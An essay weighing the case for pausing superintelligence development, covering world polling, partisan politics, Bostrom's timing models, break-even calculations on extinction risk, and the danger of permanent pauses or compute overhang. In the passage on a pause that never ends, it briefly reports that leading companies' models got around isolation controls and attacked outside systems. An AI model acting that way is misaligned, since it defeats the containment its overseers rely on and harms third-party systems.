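About 4% of the world's people live in the United States, so American polls are a poor guide to a world vote. Matthew Barnett made this objection in 2023, arguing that Americans are unusually pessimistic about AI by world standards. More recent polling supports him. In September 2026 Gallup published results from 37 countries. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that more adults felt positive about AI than negative in 34 of them. In 25, most of those who had heard of AI expected it to improve their daily lives.

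Diego-Rosell's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (2026) reports that Gallup also found high levels of worry in Western countries. In the United States, Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* found that most people think AI's current effect on society is mixed, while 35% call it negative and 10% positive.

These surveys don't settle how a vote on superintelligence would go. Someone in Lagos or Jakarta may like what AI does for a small business and still refuse to risk human extinction. Opinion may also change. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes what Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West", a tendency for people in wealthy countries with many daily users to fear more for the future. If heavy use makes people worry, people in other countries may come to share American doubts. If people in wealthy countries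 worry more because they have less to gain, people in poorer countries may stay keen on AI for a long time.

The people who would gain most from AI have the strongest complaint against a long pause. Barnett's examples are people living in poverty and people whom faster medical progress could save. Few of them are likely to march in London or Berlin. If Elmore's vote came after a century of research, almost everyone alive today would die before they could vote, including the people with the most urgent interest in the outcome.

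Elmore could reply that people need permission to endanger others, but not to refrain from building something useful. This argument is persuasive when one company holds back, but less so for a treaty, which would stop everybody else from building as well. If everyone exposed to the risk should have a say, so should everyone who loses out by waiting, which suggests holding a vote near the start of a pause and repeating it.

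### Politicisation

In 2023 Elmore called politicisation the biggest downside of public advocacy. Her nightmare was that Donald Trump would say he wanted to pause AI, and his opponents would then start to favour acceleration. She thought campaigners could do little about this except build a broad coalition, and she expected AI to become a partisan issue whether or not they campaigned.

Trump has instead opposed slowing down because he fears that China would gain an advantage, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Democrats are now more worried than Republicans. In a YouGov poll from around the start of June 2026, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. AP-NORC's figures for late September were 76% and 54%. The two pollsters worded their questions differently, so the gap may not have widened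 as much as it seems. But YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) also found a wide gap in September, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious.

Even so, the issue is not yet identified with either party. Most Republicans think AI is developing too fast, and 39% of adults told AP-NORC that they trust neither party to handle it well. A pause would need support from both parties, because it would have to survive every change of government.

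### Whether voters can keep up

In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, antra, a contributor to the research group Anima Labs, accepts that democracy tends to reach sane decisions eventually but thinks it now does so too slowly. Antra also thinks professional politicians would take over any careful plan for a pause, because public fear gives them the opportunity. Antra would rather see power pass quickly to benevolent AI systems, or to people working closely with them. This preference is hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone exposed to the risk should decide.

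The interviewer, who favoured a pause at the start, replied that governments could prepare good rules before an emergency, and that politicians would do more damage without such a plan. By the end, the interviewer had become warier of pausing. PauseAI also argues that if democracies are too slow for AI, the obvious remedy is to slow AI down. This works only if governments can agree on a pause in time, and they have not managed that since 2023.

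Antra also predicts that politics would make it almost impossible to end a pause. If so, Elmore's vote might never take place, even if most of the world came to want superintelligence. A treaty could guard against this by setting a date for the first vote, but PauseAI's proposal doesn't include such a date.

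## What would delay cost, and what would it have to achieve?

Elmore and De Simone defend a pause as a form of progress by comparing AI with aircraft. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX that lost a door in midair, and say that people want aeroplanes to be safe above all. The researcher Matthew Barnett disagreed in the comments. He said he mainly wants a plane to get him somewhere fast, and would not accept flights that were 20% safer but took twice as long. He also pointed out how much harm it would have done to hold back the covid vaccine for a decade of extra testing.

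Barnett argues that advanced AI might speed up growth, cure ageing and end global poverty. A delay would postpone these benefits, and people would die in the meantime. For those alive now, he wrote, it can look more like prolonging the world's existing catastrophes than preventing a new one. He granted that a delay might still be justified, depending on what people gain from it. If alignment research stalls, they gain less, so the harm it causes matters more.

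Some of the benefits don't require superintelligence. Ralston (2026), in *Stop!*, argues that specialised models such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, can save lives without dangerous general abilities, and that society has only begun to use the AI it has. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* argues instead that stopping AI would shut off the source of nearly all growth, like pausing electricity in 1880. That comparison goes too far for a freeze at today's frontier, which would be more like capping the size of power stations than switching them off. A pause would give up whatever superintelligence would achieve beyond what narrow and existing systems can, and nobody knows how much that is.

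### Bostrom's patient

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a detailed case against long delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026). He compares developing superintelligence to a dangerous operation that a patient with severe heart disease is considering, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette. The operation might kill the patient, but the disease will if left untreated. About 170,000 people die each day during any delay.

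In his first model, the only choices are to launch superintelligence now or never. People have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cut everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, people would have about 1,400 years left. Launching therefore raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%.

That figure depends heavily on valuing a year of life in the 28th century as much as next year. Bostrom's later models use a discount rate of 3% a year. Applying that rate to the simple choice, with constant death rates, lowers the cut-off to about 44%, or about 72% if life after superintelligence is twice as good.

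Bostrom then assumes that safety improves over time and asks how long to wait. Usually the best delay is a few years at most. A long delay is best only if the initial risk is very high and safety improves at a moderate rate. If it improves quickly, the work is soon done, and if it improves slowly, waiting gains too little. But if the risk is extremely high and hardly falls at all, the best choice in the model is never to launch. So if safety research has truly stalled, it makes more sense in this model to either go ahead or never launch, depending on the risk, than to pause for thirty years and then launch.

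The timing model is biased against short waits. It assumes everyone has the same one in 40 chance of dying every year, more than three times the actual death rate, because it spreads deaths from old age evenly over people's lives.

In another version of Bostrom's model, developers can test a finished system, launching early if it keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing. PauseAI's halt would also depend on evidence, but it would require a guarantee of safety. Bostrom's developers would often launch with a substantial risk remaining, because his tests can hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. His practical advice is to move quickly towards the capability and then perhaps pause briefly before full deployment, which puts him close to supporters of a surgical pause.

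In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly an argument for rushing, and calls that position abhorrent. But Bostrom says the analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself, and when he posted the paper on a forum, he advised readers not to fixate on the numbers. He counts only the interests of people who already exist, and left the question of humanity's long-term survival for later work.

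### How much a pause would have to improve the odds

A simpler calculation helps show what a pause without alignment progress would have to achieve. The figures here are illustrative and don't come from Barnett or Bostrom. Let *p* be the chance that advanced AI kills everyone, *m* the share of people who die each year (about 0.75%), and *L* the number of extra years each survivor gains if AI goes well.

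Suppose first that waiting doesn't change *p*, because research has stalled and governments have wasted the time. A year's delay then gives each person *p* extra years on average, since with probability *p* AI would have killed them a year sooner. It costs (1 − *p*)*mL* years, because a share *m* of people die during that year and miss the *L* years that a good outcome would have brought them. Gain and cost are equal when

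*p* / (1 − *p*) = *mL*.

The break-even risk is about 23% if *L* is 40, which might mean good medicine but no cure for ageing, and about 88% if *L* is 1,000. Someone who thinks the risk is 20% therefore loses by waiting in both cases. At that risk, the average person loses about two weeks of life from a year's delay if *L* is 40, and nearly six years if *L* is 1,000.

Now suppose a pause lasts ten years and better governance during it lowers *p* from 20%. If people have 40 years left on average, launching at once gives them 0.8 × (40 + *L*) years. With the pause, they live about 9.6 years on average before launch. If AI then goes well, they get the other 30.4 years, and the 92.5% still alive at launch also gain *L*. To break even, the pause has to lower *p* to about 19% if *L* is 40, and to about 14% if *L* is 1,000.

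The last case is never building. People with *R* years of life left gain from that choice if *p* is greater than *L*/(*R* + *L*).

| | *L* = 40 | *L* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting one year pays if *p* is above | 23% | 88% |
| A ten-year pause must cut a 20% risk by about | 1 point | 6 points |
| Never building pays if *p* is above (*R* = 40) | 50% | 96% |

If *L* is 40 and the risk is between 23% and 50%, it is worth waiting another year but not waiting for ever, because today's population is fairly young. As these people age, more of them die each year, so each further year of waiting does them more harm.

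Cutting the risk by one percentage point is a modest goal for ten years of inspections and treaties, although nobody could measure the reduction. Cutting it by six points is much harder if alignment research has made no progress. Governance can stop companies from racing and keep out the most reckless ones, but it can't make a system safe when nobody knows how. The reduction would have to come from the part of the risk caused by haste and misuse. It is very uncertain how large that part is and whether governments would use the time at all.

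### What the sum leaves out

Counting future generations makes the largest difference. If AI kills everyone, nobody is born afterwards, and a count of today's lives leaves out that loss. Bostrom now leaves out possible future people, but he notes that in 2003, when he included them, he showed that very long delays could be best for humanity in the long run if they made extinction less likely.

Even counting them, waiting carries risks. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, weighs the risk of launching against the other dangers humanity faces each year. As Bostrom summarises the model, the best time to launch is when the yearly proportional improvement in safety is only as large as the yearly risk from those dangers. If that risk is 0.1% a year, a ten-year pause has to raise humanity's chance of surviving AI from 80% to about 80.8%, which is far less than six points. But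 a pause that ends without improving safety fails even this test, because humanity runs the other risks for ten years and then takes the same gamble on AI. Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and warned that selfish actors should be willing to accept more.

Taking account of harms short of extinction mostly strengthens the case for waiting. The sum counts any future in which people survive as good, even one where a dictator owns the superintelligence or people have lost all say in how they live. If such futures are likely, *L* is worth less, and some of them may be worse than never building superintelligence. But Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, in which case people could accept a higher chance of misalignment than calculated here.

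If AI would improve people's quality of life, that favours going ahead. In Bostrom's models, this effect soon levels off. Once the years after superintelligence look attractive enough, the decision depends mainly on people's chances of living to see them, and making those years a thousand times better changes little.

Aversion to risk favours waiting. Few people would stake their life on a coin flip for the chance to double the years they have left, though it is a fair bet in expected years of life. When Bostrom accounts for this, the best delay becomes longer, but not very long. Someone who considers about seventy years a full life would also want to wait longer. Bostrom rejects that view, arguing that old age is unattractive now mainly because of illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients over eighty, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining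 year in exchange for excellent health.

Delay also affects some people more than others, which an average doesn't show. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from a risky launch and less time to wait for the risk to fall, so a government that gives priority to the worst off would have a reason to launch sooner. Elmore's objection about consent is a reason against doing so, and it applies even if the launch would have lengthened people's lives on average.

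### A pause that never ends

In his 2023 essay for the AI Pause Debate, Barnett worried more about a pause that nobody lifts than about a short one. He put the chance of open-ended restrictions that hold back advanced AI for more than ten years at 10% to 50%. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended part of its nuclear power programme for three months, and the suspension became part of a complete phase-out. Scientists lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA fairly soon, but bans on human cloning have lasted. Barnett expected restrictions on AI to last too if developers had to prove their systems safe, since he doubted that they could do so within decades, or perhaps centuries.

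Barnett also thought that such a ban would need ever harsher enforcement as training became cheaper. He estimated that training a human-level AI might eventually take only about 10^24 operations, a tenth of PauseAI's compute limit, and that this much computing cost about $1 million in 2023. Governments have failed to get rid of tax havens, and a country that broke an AI ban could gain far more than a tax haven does. He therefore concluded that keeping a ban in place for more than a few decades would probably take a global police state, though he called this uncertain. He would have accepted even that if catastrophe were clearly imminent, but in 2023 he found the arguments for catastrophe too abstract. Those arguments are less abstract now that several leading companies have reported, as Ralston notes, that their models got around controls meant to isolate them and attacked outside systems.

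One commenter replied to Barnett that countries would almost certainly give up a pause before they accepted totalitarian rule. That is plausible. If so, tyranny is less likely, but a long pause might also end before the safety problem is solved.

In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks there is little risk that AI development, once paused, would not restart for an extremely long time. She finds the contrary view so odd that she wonders whether she is missing something, and compares it to somebody on fire refusing to be put out in case they could never get warm again. She argues that people won't forget about AI if it is as good as its supporters say, and she sees no reason to assume that today's society will choose so much better than later ones. She also thinks that the harm from stopping too much is tiny compared with that from stopping too little.

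wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, expects the opposite. AI advances through better chips and growing investment, according to wolajacy, and investment depends on momentum. A pause would frighten investors and probably bring on an AI winter, a long slump in funding and interest, with only the slow improvement of chips to end it. This explains why a restart might take decades better than why it would never come.

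Bostrom describes how a pause could keep being extended. When the launch date arrives, people think "not today", like a swimmer at the edge of cold water, and they think the same at the next date. This could happen even if people were perfectly consistent. If those in charge are always healthy and not very old, they will always have good reason to wait a few more decades, and by then others like them will have taken over. He thinks competition would usually prevent this, but an international body with wide discretion over timing, such as the agency PauseAI proposes, would face little competition.

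Grace's argument is a good answer to the fear that people would lose interest. It is less relevant if alignment research fails, because PauseAI's proposal would then forbid a restart however much people wanted one. Those who agree with PauseAI about the danger will see this as the ban working as intended, but Barnett sees it as the loss of nearly everything the technology could have offered.

For almost everyone alive today, the century-long pause that Elmore accepts is the same as never, so it would increase their expected years of life only if *p* is above 50%, or above 96% if AI would have given them a thousand years. Someone who puts the risk at 20% can still support a pause that long, but needs other reasons, such as the interests of people not yet born or the wrong of gambling with people's lives without their permission. Two people could therefore agree on every number in the table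 and still disagree about the pause, because they differ over whose lives count and what one may do to them.

Medical progress could narrow the gap. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that, even without superintelligence, ageing will slow by 90% within five years. Most of them could then expect to survive a fifty-year delay, which would carry less risk of death than ten years of waiting at today's rates. If Ralston is right about specialised models, they would replace some of the benefits lost to a pause and also reduce the number of people who die during it.

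### A pause that makes things worse

The discussion so far has assumed that *p* stays the same or falls during the pause. Nora Belrose argued in her 2023 essay that it could rise, partly because alignment research would suffer. A defender of an unconditional pause already allows for that, but two further effects could make a pause without alignment progress a net loss rather than just a waste of time.

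First, a pause could move development to less careful places. Belrose assumed that only some countries would pause, since each has a strong economic and military reason to stay out. The researchers who care least about safety would then work for laboratories in the other countries, perhaps remotely. Illegal laboratories inside the pausing countries could rent computers abroad. Governments outside the pause would invest heavily to get ahead, and relations might turn hostile enough for war.

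The usual objection to a pause is that authoritarian states might build AI first. PauseAI asks for a global pause, so this objection applies to the partial pause that campaigners might get instead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes Amodei as calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, replies that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that America is serious, and then negotiate. If China kept racing, he would resume, as slowly as possible without losing. That limits the damage from a failed attempt, but PauseAI's conditions for restarting don't include resuming if China keeps racing.

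A global pause would reduce the displacement but create other risks. Bostrom observes that a tightly enforced treaty leaves nowhere for development to continue, so a ban is more likely to become permanent and its enforcers may become too powerful. Looser enforcement lowers those risks but leaves development to the least cooperative states and to secret programmes.

Belrose also worried about overhang, in which better chips and algorithms build up during a pause and allow a sudden jump in capability when it ends. The computing power a given sum buys had doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate it would grow 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, developers could train systems far more capable than any they had studied. Belrose thought most of the danger from misaligned AI lay in such jumps, because people need to see a system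 misbehave, correct it and try again before they build a much stronger one. A gradual end would help, but she doubted that politics would produce a careful schedule.

Elmore replies that a pause would reduce demand for advanced chips and for people with AI skills, so both would improve more slowly than in a race. wolajacy's AI winter, if it came, would support her. The more a pause reduces investment, the harder it is to restart AI and the smaller the overhang, so the critics can't fully press both objections. But chips have many other uses, and small groups can improve algorithms cheaply. PauseAI's 2024 proposal would restrict progress in both chips and algorithms, which brings back Barnett's worry about enforcement.

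In the AI Pause Debate, Elmore conceded that overhang could in principle make a pause too dangerous. She worried most about algorithms, which are harder to regulate than hardware. If they kept improving while the limit on computing power stayed the same, the first large training run afterwards might unexpectedly produce an unaligned superintelligence. On balance, she still expected a pause to gain time for alignment research and for dealing with the overhang.

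One remedy she mentioned is to raise the limit on computing power in small, scheduled steps, so that capability never jumps. That might suit a pause during which safety improves. But if alignment research has stalled, each step permits a stronger system that nobody can show to be safe, which is what the pause was meant to prevent. Keeping the limit fixed avoids this, although the overhang then grows every year. The overhang does no harm while the limit holds, but if the pause breaks down after thirty years with alignment still unsolved, people could be in more danger than if they had never paused.
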